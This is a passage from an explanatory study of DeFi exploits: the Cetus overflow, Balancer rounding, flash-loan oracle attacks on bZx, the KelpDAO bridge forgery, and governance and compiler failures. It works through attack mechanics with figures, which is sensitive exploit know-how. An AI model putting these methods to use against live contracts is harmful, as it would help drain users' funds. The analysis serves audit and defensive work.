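The contract had 256 bits for each intermediate result, so it could only hold numbers below $2^{256}$. Multiplying by $2^{64}$ was therefore safe only if $L \times (q_1 - q_0)$ was below $2^{192}$. Move stops a program when an ordinary multiplication gives too large a result. But Cetus multiplied by shifting the binary digits 64 places to the left, and Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) explains that Move silently drops any digits that a shift pushes off the end. For this reason the arithmetic library, integer-mate, had a function that checked the number first:

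```
function checked_shlw(n):
    if n > (2^64 - 1) * 2^192:
        report an overflow
    else:
        return n shifted left by 64 bits
```

The bound should have been $2^{192}$, but the code set it to nearly $2^{256}$, so almost every number that was too large passed the check.

The same mistake is easier to see in decimal. Suppose a calculator that multiplies numbers by 10 has room for only four digits and drops any extra digits on the left. It should reject any number that is 1,000 or more. With Cetus's mistake, it rejects only numbers above 9,000. If someone enters 1,001, the answer should be 10,010, but the calculator drops the leading 1 and shows 10.

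On 22 May 2025 an attacker did this with a liquidity of about $10^{34}$. Multiplying this by the difference between the square roots gave slightly more than $2^{192}$. The shift dropped the leading digit and left only the small excess. After the division and rounding up, the contract required a payment of one unit of the token, when the correct payment was about $3 \times 10^{25}$ units. Dedaub found that the attacker had used one of the contract's own functions to calculate the numbers.

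In the transaction that Dedaub traced, the attacker borrowed 10 million haSUI, a token on Sui, through a flash swap, which works like a flash loan. According to Cetus, this pushed the pool's price down. He then opened a position in a narrow range far above that price, paid his one unit, and used the enormous share he received to withdraw the pool's real tokens. After repaying the swap, he had about 5.7 million SUI, the blockchain's own currency. He did the same to other pools and took about $223 million in total.

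The library had this check because an auditor had recommended it. In early 2023 the firm OtterSec reviewed an earlier version of Cetus for another blockchain, Aptos, and warned that an unchecked shift could lose digits. The recommended function, checked_shlw, solved the problem on Aptos. A few months later the developers moved the code to Sui and introduced the wrong bound. Dedaub reports that OtterSec and another firm, MoveBit, audited the Sui version without finding the error.

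A third firm, Zellic, reviewed Cetus shortly before the theft. *CetusProtocol* (Lee and Hwang, 2025), the report on that audit, lists three findings, all informational. Zellic later told the publisher of Rekt's *Cetus* that integer-mate had been outside the audit's scope. Dedaub thinks the same may be true of the other two audits. But Cetus said that auditors had reviewed both its contracts and the libraries those contracts used. In a statement quoted in Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security*, it admitted that these audits and the libraries' wide use "gave us a sense that we had done enough".

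Wide use was poor evidence of safety. A scan described in Verichains' *Multiple Sui Projects Previously Exposed to Critical Math Bug* found the same faulty function in three other projects. Two had repaired it by then, and the third wasn't using it. Ordinary trades never produce numbers near $2^{192}$, so years of successful use would not have revealed the mistake. Even after the theft drew attention to the code, an August 2025 audit listed in Move Maverick's *Low Findings* found another overflow mistake in integer-mate, this one of low severity.

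### The freeze on Sui

Cetus disabled its main pools within 30 minutes, but the money had already gone. About $60 million went to Ethereum, and the other $162 million or so was still in two accounts on Sui. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* reports that Sui's validators began voting to reject the attacker's transactions within an hour and 20 minutes of the attack. Once those in favour held more than a third of the total stake (the currency that validators and their backers lock up, which determines how much each validator's vote counts), the attacker could no longer move the money on Sui.

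Recovering the money in the attacker's two accounts required a change to the blockchain's rules. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* describes a proposed upgrade that would let another address act for those accounts, without the attacker's signature, in two transactions fixed in advance. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The money then went to a wallet that needed four of six signatures, with Cetus, the foundation and OtterSec each holding two keys. OtterSec, which had missed the bug, was to check that each payment matched the published recovery plan. Cetus planned to cover the rest of the loss from its own treasury and a loan from the foundation.

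Critics objected that validators who can freeze a thief's account can freeze anyone's. The foundation had tried to limit the power it was asking for by leaving its own stake out of the vote, and the upgrade allowed only two transactions. Those safeguards were reasonable for this upgrade, but they don't answer the objection, because the validators had frozen the accounts days before the vote. Ethereum's fork had raised the same issue, but it took weeks, while Sui's validators stopped the money within hours.

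### Balancer: a rounding error repeated many times

Suppose a shop sells sweets for 1.9 coins each and rounds every bill down to a whole coin. Ten sweets cost 19 coins if bought together, but only 10 if bought one at a time. If the shop also buys sweets back at 1.9 coins each, a customer can buy ten one at a time, return them together for 19 coins and start again. The shop could prevent this by rounding its bills up.

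Balancer V2, an exchange on Ethereum and several other blockchains, had pools for tokens of similar value, such as ether and tokens that represent ether deposited elsewhere. To compare them, the contract multiplied each amount by an exchange rate and rounded the result down. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that it should have rounded up the amount a trader was taking out. Rounding down made the pool price the trade as if the trader were taking slightly less.

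Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, give an example from the attack. The attacker traded 17 of the token's smallest units at a rate of about 1.058, which made them worth 17.99, but the pool rounded this down to 17. On a trade of 17 million units, the same rounding would have lost less than one unit out of almost 18 million. Seventeen units are worth far less than a cent, so stealing fractions of them looks pointless.

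Two features of the exchange made the exploit profitable. Balancer let a trader make many swaps in one transaction and settle only the totals at the end. These pools also issued shares in themselves and traded those shares like any other token. A trader could therefore sell a pool its own shares without yet having them, as long as he supplied them before the transaction ended.

In an example with invented figures, a pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and has issued 1,000,000 shares, each worth one token. The attacker sells it 999,000 shares he doesn't have and receives 999,000 tokens. The pool now holds 1,000 tokens and counts only 1,000 shares as outstanding. With so little in the pool, rounding errors matter, and he makes a long series of small swaps that use them to cut its value from 1,000 tokens to 500. The price of a share falls to half a token. He then buys the 999,000 shares he owes for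 499,500 tokens and keeps the other 499,500. The rounding errors took only 500 tokens from the pool, but they halved the price of the 999,000 shares he owed.

On 3 November 2025, the real attacker reduced the pools' balances to around 100,000 of the smallest units or less. Brener and colleagues describe how he then repeated a set of three swaps. The first brought the pool to a balance where rounding would do the most damage, often 18 units. The second exploited the rounding, typically with a swap of 17 units. The third restored the balances so he could start again. By the end he could claim most of the pool's money.

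AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports that Balancer's own post-mortem put the theft at $121.1 million, of which the project and its helpers protected or recovered $45.7 million. The recovery depended on who happened to control the stolen tokens and the blockchains they were on. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* reports that StakeWise, which issues one of the stolen tokens, destroyed about $19 million of them in the attacker's wallets. Berachain, another blockchain, halted its whole network, and the operator of a trading bot who had intercepted about $12 million there promised to return it. The attacker got around a freeze on a third blockchain, Sonic.

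### What Balancer's auditors had checked

The developer who wrote the faulty line acknowledged in a comment beside it that some amounts should be rounded up, but expected the effect to be minimal. The developer added that there would be no error unless someone overrode the function that supplied the multiplier. This was correct at first, because the multiplier only adjusted for the number of decimal places, so it was a whole number and left nothing to round. In July 2021 the developers overrode the function in a new type of pool to include exchange rates. On 20 September they did so again, in the type of pool that the attacker emptied four years later.

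OpenZeppelin audited Balancer V2 twice in 2021. The first audit, in February and March, covered the line and its comment while the comment was still true. The second ended on 10 September, ten days before the vulnerable type of pool was added. The July override was already in the repository during the second audit, but that audit covered only changes to two other parts of the code.

The firm Trail of Bits came closest. In April 2021 it found similar rounding errors and wrote an appendix on how to avoid them. In October, while reviewing another type of pool, it reported a rounding problem but couldn't determine whether anyone could exploit it, and graded it "undetermined severity". Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says the attacker used this vulnerability. In September 2022 the firm reviewed the pools that he later emptied, but that review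 excluded the library containing their pricing formula.

This exclusion may not fully explain why the bug was missed. Certora and OpenZeppelin both locate the faulty rounding in a function that runs before the pricing formula, and Trail of Bits doesn't say in its article whether that function was in scope.

Certora had also used formal verification on Balancer's stable pools in 2022. It proved that users' balances never add up to more than the total number of shares, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. Even if both proofs are correct, the theft was still possible, because neither covers how much a share must be worth. Certora now names two conditions that would have exposed the flaw: a trader must not profit from swapping one token for another and back, and no operation may lower the value of a share. It also says it had simplified the pricing functions to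 make the proofs manageable, which can hide small rounding errors.

Certora found the cause less than three hours after the attack began. Several firms had missed the flaw for years, but Certora could see from the attacker's transactions which pools and swaps to examine.

Trail of Bits says in its defence that the industry didn't regard rounding as a serious danger in 2021, and that it warned about rounding anyway. It has since made its grading stricter, and code without a thorough rounding strategy now gets "weak" for arithmetic instead of the "moderate" that Balancer got. Brener and colleagues blame isolated audits, because four firms reviewed Balancer V2 with different scopes and none followed the code as it changed. They recommend a continuing relationship with one firm. OpenZeppelin sells such a service, so it has an interest in this advice, but the dates of its two audits support the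 advice.

Audits of Balancer have also prevented losses. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024), a review of the next version, found three high-severity flaws, each of which could have let an attacker drain the contract that holds all the pools' money.

### Different causes, different remedies

Cetus's mistake was the easiest of the three to find. A tester who knew nothing about exchanges could have entered $2^{192}$ into checked_shlw and seen it return zero instead of reporting an overflow. But someone had to decide to test the function, and it seemed safe because it had a reassuring name, came from a library that other projects used, and was added because of an earlier audit. Including the library in the scope of every audit would have taken little extra work.

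A reviewer of the Euler change needed to look at code outside the change itself. Comparing the new function with its neighbours would have shown that a check was missing. To see why that mattered, the reviewer had to work out from the liquidation rules what a customer with very large debts could gain by making himself insolvent.

More reading of the code would probably have helped least with Balancer, because the developers had described the rounding in a comment and Trail of Bits had reported it. Nobody had a good estimate of the damage it could cause, which required combining the rounding with delayed settlement, tradable shares and an almost empty pool. A firm that can't find an attack in the time available must either demand a repair that may be unnecessary or record a doubt that the client may not act on. Rounding every amount in the pool's favour would have avoided that choice, and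 Balancer's developers adopted explicit rounding rules for the next version.

When an audited contract is exploited, auditors most often reply that the flaw was out of scope, and that mostly seems to be true. But auditors also miss flaws that were in scope. In November 2023 Raft, which issued a token meant to be worth a dollar, lost money through contracts that Trail of Bits and the audit platform Hats Finance had reviewed. Trail of Bits had missed the bug, and Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin said in Blockworks' *Latest DeFi exploits show audits are no guarantee* that the problem did not come from a mismatch between the audited and the deployed code. Trail of Bits had told Raft in its report that Raft's testing could be better, and Lewellen thought projects were too ready to skip such advice and treat an audit as permission to launch.

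## Losses that arose from combining contracts

An exchange and a lender can each follow their own rules exactly and still lose money when combined. Suppose a pool on an exchange holds 1,000 ETH (ether) and 2,000,000 tokens worth one dollar each and, for simplicity, charges no fees. The pool keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so anyone who adds dollar tokens can take out ether until the product is back at 2 billion. The price it quotes is the ratio of the two amounts, $2,000 per ETH.

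An attacker takes a flash loan of $2,000,000 and spends all of it in the pool. The pool now holds 4,000,000 dollars and needs only 500 ETH to keep the product the same, so he receives the other 500:

$$1{,}000 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 500 \times 4{,}000{,}000$$

The pool's quote is now 4,000,000 divided by 500, or $8,000 per ETH. A lender uses this quote as its oracle and lends up to 75% of the value of a customer's collateral. The attacker deposits his 500 ETH, which the lender values at $4,000,000, and borrows $3,000,000. He repays the flash loan, keeps $1,000,000 and leaves the 500 ETH with the lender.

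The lender has paid out $3,000,000 and holds ether worth $1,000,000 at the old price, so it has lost $2,000,000. The attacker has $1,000,000 of that, and the other $1,000,000 is in the pool, whose contents are worth $5,000,000 at the old price instead of $4,000,000. The next trader who notices can take the pool's gain by selling it 500 ETH for $2,000,000.

An auditor of the pool would find that the product stayed constant, and an auditor of the lender would find that the loan was within the 75% limit. The mistake is assuming that the pool's quote is what ether is worth. In the lender's code, that assumption is a single ordinary-looking call to another contract.

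### What a flash loan changes

The profit depends on how far the attacker can push the price. If he spent $500,000, he would get 200 ETH and raise the quoted price to only $3,125. The lender would give him $468,750 against the ether, less than he paid for it. The attack becomes profitable when he spends more than about $667,000. If he spent $4,000,000, he would make a profit of $5,000,000, provided the lender had $9,000,000 to lend.

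Flash loans let anyone borrow these sums at very little risk, because an attacker whose attack fails loses only the gas fee. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, report that Aave, a large lender, charged a fee of 0.09%, which is $1,800 on a loan of $2,000,000. By September 2020, Aave's pool for such loans had passed $1 billion.

Banning flash loans would not fix the lender, because a rich attacker could still do all this with his own money. Qin and colleagues describe flash loans as a way to accelerate attacks. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists seven attacks that used them between October 2020 and April 2022, each costing at least $24 million. One was the attack on Beanstalk, in which the attacker borrowed votes.

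### The bZx attacks of February 2020

bZx was a platform where traders could borrow money to enlarge their bets. Two attacks in four days made it the standard example of a price attack, and Qin and colleagues reconstructed both from the blockchain's records.

On 15 February an attacker took a flash loan of 10,000 ETH from the lender dYdX. He deposited 5,500 ETH with another lender, Compound, and borrowed 112 WBTC, a token that represents bitcoin. Then he used 1,300 ETH as collateral at bZx to bet that ether would fall against bitcoin. bZx added 4,338 ETH of its lenders' money and exchanged the total for WBTC on Uniswap.

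The Uniswap pool held only 2,818 ETH and 77 WBTC, so bZx's order was twice the size of the pool's ETH holdings. bZx received 51 WBTC at about 110 ETH each, up from 37 before the attack. The purchase raised the price of WBTC on Uniswap, and the attacker then sold the pool his 112 WBTC at about 61 ETH each.

| Step | ETH in hand | WBTC in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Take the flash loan | 10,000 | 0 |
| Deposit 5,500 ETH with Compound, borrow WBTC | 4,500 | 112 |
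| Put up 1,300 ETH at bZx | 3,200 | 112 |
| Sell the WBTC on Uniswap | 10,071 | 0 |
| Repay the flash loan | 71 | 0 |

He still owed Compound 112 WBTC. Over the next two days he bought them in small amounts for 4,378 ETH, repaid Compound and got his 5,500 ETH back. His total profit was 1,194 ETH. bZx's lenders lost 2,331 ETH, because the WBTC bZx had bought was worth less than half of what they had lent.

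This attack depended partly on an ordinary bug. bZx's contracts contained a check that would have stopped a bet already underwater, but the code did not call it properly. The attack of 18 February is a purer case of a loss from combining contracts, and it resembles the example at the start of this section.

The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH and spent 900 of it on sUSD, a token meant to be worth a dollar, on Uniswap and Kyber. bZx took its sUSD price from these two exchanges. The purchases cut the amount of sUSD that one ETH bought there from 268 to about 108, so bZx valued sUSD at roughly two and a half times its worth. The attacker then spent another 3,518 ETH on sUSD at a third exchange, where the price hadn't moved, and borrowed 6,799 ETH from bZx with all of the sUSD as collateral. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had 2,381 ETH left, and bZx's lenders had lost about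 2,700 ETH.

Qin and colleagues then asked how much more the attackers could have taken by using different amounts in the same steps. They treated each step as a function from one state to the next, as Zhou and colleagues did with whole transactions, but left the attacker's amounts as unknowns. They chained these functions into one formula that gives the final profit for any choice of amounts. A standard solver then searched for the amounts with the highest profit, subject to conditions such as no balance falling below zero. The search took 6 milliseconds for the 15 February attack and 13 milliseconds for the 18 February attack.

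The solver's best profit for the 15 February attack was 2,779 ETH, more than twice what the attacker made. When the researchers tested the solver's amounts on a private copy of the blockchain, they had to reduce them slightly because the formulas only approximated the real contracts. The best version of the 18 February attack needed more gas than a block allowed at the time. A smaller version would have fitted within the limit and earned 4,167 ETH, 75% more than the real attack.

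The amount stolen in a past attack is a poor guide to how much the attacker could have taken. Once someone has found a sequence of calls that works, choosing the amounts takes little time or computation. A defender could run the same calculation before launch, but she would have to know the sequence.

### KelpDAO: a forged message

The bZx attackers moved a price, but the attacker who took about $292 million from KelpDAO in April 2026 did not. The damage from the KelpDAO theft spread to lenders whose own contracts had no fault.

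Kelp accepts ether, stakes it on Ethereum to earn interest, and gives depositors a token called rsETH. To use rsETH on another blockchain, a holder locks it in a contract on Ethereum, and a contract on the other blockchain issues the same number of copies. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) states the invariant that the amount of locked rsETH must never be less than the total number of copies.

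The contract on Ethereum can't read another blockchain's ledger. When someone destroys copies there to get their rsETH back, the contract relies on messages carried by a system called LayerZero, and on verifiers who confirm that each message is genuine. A verifier is in effect an oracle for events on the other blockchain. Kelp's contract required only one verifier, and the company behind LayerZero ran it.

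According to LayerZero's incident report, an attacker tricked one of the company's developers on 6 March, six weeks before the theft, and obtained keys to its cloud systems. The attacker tampered with the servers that supplied the verifier with blockchain data, so that they sent false data to the verifier but accurate data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. The attacker then flooded an outside provider with traffic, which left the verifier dependent on two compromised servers. The security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike attribute the attack to a North Korean group.

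At 17:35 UTC on 18 April, the verifier approved a forged message that appeared to come from the Unichain blockchain. The message was number 308, but Unichain's counter was still at 307. The contract on Ethereum released 116,500 rsETH, leaving 223. The verifier also approved a second forged message, for another 40,000 rsETH, but Kelp had already frozen the recipient's address, which prevented that loss.

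Kelp and LayerZero disagreed about who was to blame. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the next day, said that Kelp had ignored advice to use several verifiers. Crypto Valley Journal's *KelpDAO chain reaction* reports Kelp's reply that LayerZero's own quick-start guide showed only one. LayerZero later conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack*. The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN* reports that LayerZero also said Kelp had cut the number of verifiers it required from two to one, and that Kelp said LayerZero had approved the change.

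The theft required both the tampered servers, which came first, and Kelp's setting, under which nobody else had to agree. OpenZeppelin points out that contract audits do not normally examine such settings or the servers behind them.

### How the loss reached the lenders

The attacker deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH with Aave, on the Ethereum and Arbitrum blockchains, and used them as collateral to borrow about $193 million worth of ether tokens, which were much easier to sell.

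Aave's contracts worked as designed. They accepted rsETH, looked up its price, which had not changed, and allowed very large loans against it because its price normally follows ether's. Crypto Valley Journal reports that Aave's token holders had raised the loan limit in January from 92.5% to 93% of the collateral's value. Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026) says that its emergency team started to freeze the rsETH markets at 18:52, 77 minutes after the theft.

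The stolen tokens were genuine, and Kelp still held the ether behind them. But there were now about 112,000 more claims on that ether than Kelp could honour in full, so Kelp had to decide whose claims to cut. Aave estimated its losses for two possible decisions.

If Kelp spread the loss over all holders, each rsETH would lose about 15% of its value. A borrower with $100 of rsETH and a debt of $93 would then have collateral worth $85, leaving the lender $8 short. Aave would lose $123.7 million across all such loans. If only the copies on other blockchains bore the loss, they would fall by about 74% and Aave would lose $230.1 million. On the blockchain Mantle, the loss would be 71% of the WETH that customers had deposited.

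Customers who had never used rsETH were affected immediately. Depositors rushed to withdraw their WETH from Aave until all that remained on five blockchains was lent out, and the other depositors had to wait for their money. At least nine projects took emergency measures, and the lenders SparkLend, Fluid, Compound and Euler froze their rsETH markets. Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack* gives an estimate of $246 million for the combined bad debt of Aave and Compound.

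Other projects then covered the gap. OAK Research lists pledges that include 25,000 ETH from Aave's treasury and 5,000 from EtherFi, a competitor of Kelp. One obstacle was that Aave's oracle still showed the attacker's loans as solvent, so nobody could liquidate them. Aave had to change its own price for rsETH through a governance process (The Block, *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*, 2026). Replacement collateral arrived by late May, and Aave declared its markets back to normal. But four months after the theft, Protos found that the assets in Aave's contracts were still 43% lower.

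The day after the theft, LayerZero wrote that there was "zero contagion" to other assets or applications. It meant the other applications that used its messages, and the statement seems to have been true of those, but it was false of the lenders that accepted rsETH.

### Price attacks with other causes

*Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that reviewers who look only for prices an attacker can move will miss most attacks in this family. It covers 276 real attacks between October 2020 and March 2026, with losses of about $524 million, and 91 serious flaws that auditors on Code4rena, a platform for competitive audits, found before anyone exploited them. Two researchers independently sorted the cases by cause, and a third settled their disagreements.

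The classification has eleven causes. Trusting a live market price, as the lender in the worked example did, accounts for 27.2% of the real attacks. In another 26.1%, a token's own contract changed the amount of the token in an exchange's pool. LUME, for example, had a function that let anyone destroy anyone else's tokens, and an attacker used it to destroy tokens in a pool. If half of a pool's tokens disappear while its dollars stay, the quoted price doubles, and someone who bought tokens beforehand can sell them at a profit. A better oracle would not help, because the pool itself trades at the false price.

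Other attacks exploited a lender's or exchange's own bookkeeping, or the order of its steps. The lender Kashi checked whether a borrower was solvent before it updated the exchange rate used in the check, so it could approve a loan at the old rate that it would have rejected at the new one.

The auditors' findings differed from the real attacks. Few involved a token's contract changing a pool, and 34.1% were errors in internal bookkeeping, compared with about a fifth of the attacks. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful projects have learnt to avoid the token problem. Another possible reason is that the makers of small, badly written tokens seldom pay for a competitive audit.

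The researchers also compared seven detection tools. SmartCat did best on the full set, flagging 139 of the 276 attacks, or 50.4%. But it looks for suspicious behaviour in the attacker's contract, which doesn't exist before launch, so it can't warn a developer in advance. DeFiScope, which Wu and colleagues could not rerun, had caught 76 of 95 attacks, but its developers tested it on their own smaller dataset, using records of attacks that had already happened.

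GPTScan uses a language model to help analyze the victim's source code. It found 134 of the attacks and raised false alarms on 54 of 441 well-regarded applications. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer one might do better. But GPTScan missed some attacks before the model received any code, because it first filters functions by their names and certain keywords. The faulty function in a token called WSM, "fetchPrice", took its price straight from an exchange. It matched none of the filter's rules, so the model never received it.

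### Counting the combinations

The attack in the worked example takes five calls: take the flash loan, buy ether, deposit it, borrow against it and repay. Five calls can be ordered in 120 ways ($5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1$), and only this order works. A reviewer given these five calls could quickly rule out most of the other orders, since the attacker can't deposit ether before buying it.

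But she would first have to know which five calls to consider. Suppose the exchange, the lender and the flash loan provider have ten functions each. If calls may repeat, there are $30^5$ sequences of five calls, or about 24 million. If each call can also take just a hundred possible amounts, the number of cases rises to $2.4 \times 10^{17}$, and a computer testing a million cases a second would need about 7,700 years to try them all.

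If someone deploys a fourth contract with ten functions, the number of possible five-call sequences rises from 24 million to 102 million, even though the other three contracts haven't changed. Five calls is also short for an attack. The thief who emptied Balancer's pools repeated a set of three swaps many times.

These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, because a search program can drop a hopeless sequence after its first call, and the solver that Qin and colleagues used did not have to try amounts one by one. However, no program can search combinations that include contracts that don't exist yet.

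A reviewer can avoid much of the counting by asking, for each outside value, what would happen if an attacker controlled it. For the lender in the example, she only needs to ask what happens if the price is four times too high, which she can do without a list of exchanges. She still needs a limit on how wrong the price could be, because a lender designed to withstand any error in the price could never make a loan.

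### Defences and their costs

The simplest protection would be to stop contracts from calling each other freely, but this would also remove much of what makes them useful. For example, a new lender can use an existing exchange instead of building its own. Cao, Zou and Cheng (2021) wrote in *Flashot* that people could create huge wealth by combining DeFi's building blocks.

Most flash loans also seem to be legitimate. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 Aave flash loans between January and September 2020, used mainly for liquidations and for trades that profit from price differences between exchanges. In one such trade, a trader borrowed about $2 million, swapped one dollar-pegged token for another in one pool, swapped back in a second pool and kept about $16,000. These trades bring the exchanges' prices closer together, and in this case the trader needed almost no capital of their own.

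A lender can protect itself against flash loans by using a time-averaged price. A price that lasts for only one transaction has no effect on a 30-minute average. Even an attacker who used his own money to hold the price at $8,000 for 12 seconds would raise that average from $2,000 to only $2,040.

The drawback is that the average is out of date whenever the real price moves quickly. Suppose ether falls from $2,000 to $1,200 and stays there for ten minutes. The average is still $1,733, and 75% of that is $1,300. Anyone can buy ether for $1,200, borrow $1,300 against it and never repay the loan. Falls of 40% are rare for ether but less rare for small tokens. Fixed or outdated prices caused only five of the 367 cases that Wu and colleagues collected, so this drawback may be acceptable.

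Using several oracles helps only if an attacker can't manipulate them all. bZx used two and took whichever price was less favourable to the borrower, but 900 ETH was enough to distort both. More oracles also cost more to run, and they will sometimes disagree, so the lender must choose one or stop lending until they agree. Similarly, a second, independent verifier would very probably have stopped the theft from Kelp's bridge, but a bridge that needs two approvals stops working whenever either verifier is offline.

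Neither kind of oracle protection would have prevented Aave's loss, because its price for rsETH was the same before and after the theft. An exposure limit works whatever the cause, because a lender that accepts at most $50 million of a token as collateral can't lose more than it lends against that amount. Lending less against each dollar of collateral also helps. If Aave had capped loans at 75% of the collateral's value instead of 93%, ordinary loans would have stayed fully covered after a 15% fall in rsETH. But honest borrowers would then have needed $133 of collateral for every $100 they borrowed, instead of about $108.

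In November 2026 Aave was considering a plan to accept fewer assets in its main market. EconoTimes' *Rocket Pool Seeks a Separate Aave Risk Review for rETH Token* (2026) reports that Rocket Pool objected and wanted Aave to assess its token, rETH, which is similar to rsETH, separately. On 9 November, 317 positions used $81.8 million of rETH as collateral for $35.4 million of debt. If Aave stopped accepting rETH, those borrowers would have to find other collateral or repay, even if nothing was wrong with the token.

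## When the approved code was not what ran, or did not do what voters expected

Aave's token holders vote on many of its settings, including how much customers may borrow against rsETH. Many DeFi projects make such decisions through governance proposals, in which voters approve a program and a contract then runs it. This is the closest established practice to approving a plan written as code.

### From publication to execution

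A governance proposal has two parts. The description explains in ordinary language what the proposer wants to change and why. The payload lists the calls that the project's governance contract will make if the vote succeeds, with an address, function and inputs for each. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that nothing in the process forces the two to match.

A typical example is from ENS, which gives Ethereum addresses readable names. ENS's *[EP 6.41] [Executable] Endowment permissions to KPK* describes a routine update to what the manager of the project's endowment may do with its money. The page links to a forum discussion and the vote, and its summary lists the new investments, including two services for staking ether. A voter who knows the field can judge whether these are sensible. But to check that the payload grants these permissions and no others, she would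 have to decode the calls and look up the contracts they address. Cai and colleagues assume that few voters do this, because most lack the time or skill.

Each token usually carries one vote. A proposal passes if it has a majority and reaches the quorum, the minimum number of votes required. Many projects then impose a timelock, a waiting period before the payload runs. The DAO's waiting period allowed time for a rescue by accident, but a timelock is designed to do so, and it also lets people inspect the payload once more.

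After the timelock expires, someone triggers execution and the governance contract makes the proposal's calls. This contract often has an owner's powers over the whole project, so a payload of a few lines may empty the treasury, change a lender's oracles or point a proxy to a new logic contract.

### Reviewed code that differed from the code that ran

In the Vyper case of July 2023, the compiler caused the difference between the approved code and what ran. Vyper is an alternative to Solidity for writing Ethereum contracts, and it has a built-in lock against reentrancy. The programmer writes the lock's name above each function that the lock should protect. Functions with the same lock name should share one lock, so that nobody can enter one while another is still running.

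Three versions of the Vyper compiler, released in 2021, gave every function a separate lock, even when the programmer had used the same lock name for several functions. Suppose a pool's withdrawal and deposit functions both use the lock name "lock". According to the source code, nobody can deposit in the middle of a withdrawal, but in the bytecode a withdrawal sets one marker and a deposit checks a different one. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* shows this in the instructions of an affected contract.

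On 30 July 2023 attackers used the flaw on several pools at the exchange Curve. These pools sent out ether before updating their records and relied on the lock to make that safe. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, estimates that the attackers took $70 million and that rescuers using the same flaw reduced the loss to about $52 million.

The post-mortem by Vyper's developers explains why the mistake lasted so long. They had introduced it while repairing another bug in the locks, and they had no test in which a caller entered a second function with the same lock name. They fixed the mistake in late 2021 and added the missing test, but the note on the first part of the fix described wasted storage space, not a broken lock. They didn't realise what the bug meant for contracts already in use, and they didn't warn the projects that might be affected. Those contracts remained vulnerable for another 20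 months.

Verifying the source could not have exposed the problem, because recompiling it with the same compiler version produces the same broken lock, so the result matches the deployed program. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to test the compiled program, or at least read its instructions.

In May 2023, token holders of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' ether to hide who paid whom, passed a proposal described as repeating the logic of an earlier one. The governance contract recorded the address of the approved program but not its contents, and the proposer replaced the program at that address before execution. Deployed code normally can't be changed, but Ethereum then allowed this in certain circumstances. A 2024 change to the network has largely removed that exception.

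The substituted program gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, more than all the other holders combined. The attacker took tokens worth a few million dollars at most, then proposed to give back control, and that proposal passed. The delay before execution had not helped, because anyone who inspected the address during that time would have found the program the voters had approved.

The largest loss, which involved no token vote, was at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that used a wallet contract requiring several signatures. On 21 February 2025, several employees signed what their screens showed as a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the data they signed replaced the contract's logic and gave the attackers control of the wallet's contents. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) puts the loss at $1.44 billion.

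The wallet contract worked as its developers intended. It checked the signatures and executed the transaction that the employees had signed. More signatures would have helped only if one of the signers had decoded the data without relying on the screen that misled the others. An audit of the contract would not have covered that screen. Beyer explains that a conventional audit leaves out the website that displays transactions, how signers store their keys, and the software that other companies supply.

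### Honest proposals with a mistake

Compound, a lender, rewards its customers with tokens. For each market, its contract kept a running total of the rewards per unit deposited. It also recorded what that total was when each customer was last paid. A customer was owed the increase since then, multiplied by her deposit. If the total had risen from 1,000 to 1,003 and she had deposited 10 units, she was due 30.

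Proposal 62, which Compound executed at the end of September 2021, replaced this contract with one that could set different rewards for depositors and borrowers. The new totals started at a large number instead of zero. For simplicity, suppose they started at 1,000. A customer whose note still stood at zero should have been moved up to 1,000 before the contract calculated her reward, and the code tried to do so:

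```
if note == 0 and total > 1000:
    note = 1000
reward = (total - note) * deposit
```

In a market that had not paid any rewards, the total was still exactly 1,000. The condition required more than 1,000, so the note stayed at zero. As a result, the contract owed the customer 1,000 for each unit she had deposited, when it should have owed her nothing. The developer should have written "greater than or equal to".

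People noticed within hours, but nobody could pause the rewards because every change had to go through a vote and a timelock, which took about a week. Meanwhile, customers kept claiming tokens, and someone called a public function that released more of them into the faulty contract. Estimates at the time put the amount at risk at up to about $160 million, though some recipients returned what they had received.

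The mistake at Nomad was in a single setting. Nomad was a bridge that, like Kelp's, passed messages between blockchains to release money. Its contract kept a list of trusted values and accepted a message if someone had proved that the message belonged to one of them. A message that nobody had proved had the default value of zero. In June 2022 Nomad's developers set up a new version of the contract with zero on the trusted list, so it accepted every message without proof.

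On 1 August 2022 hundreds of people emptied the bridge, many by copying an earlier thief's transaction and replacing the address with their own. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* gives the loss as $190 million. The same code would have rejected the false messages if it had been given a different starting value. An auditor who read only the code would have had to ask what value the developers would enter.

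Protos also reports that the theft from Nomad cut deposits at Moonwell, a lender, by 80%. On 15 February 2026, Moonwell executed a proposal that changed the oracle contracts from which it read prices, including the price of cbETH, a token that represents staked ether and was worth about 1.12 ETH. The oracle should have multiplied this exchange rate by the dollar price of ether, but according to Moonwell's post-mortem, which Protos quotes, it used the exchange rate alone. Moonwell therefore valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12.

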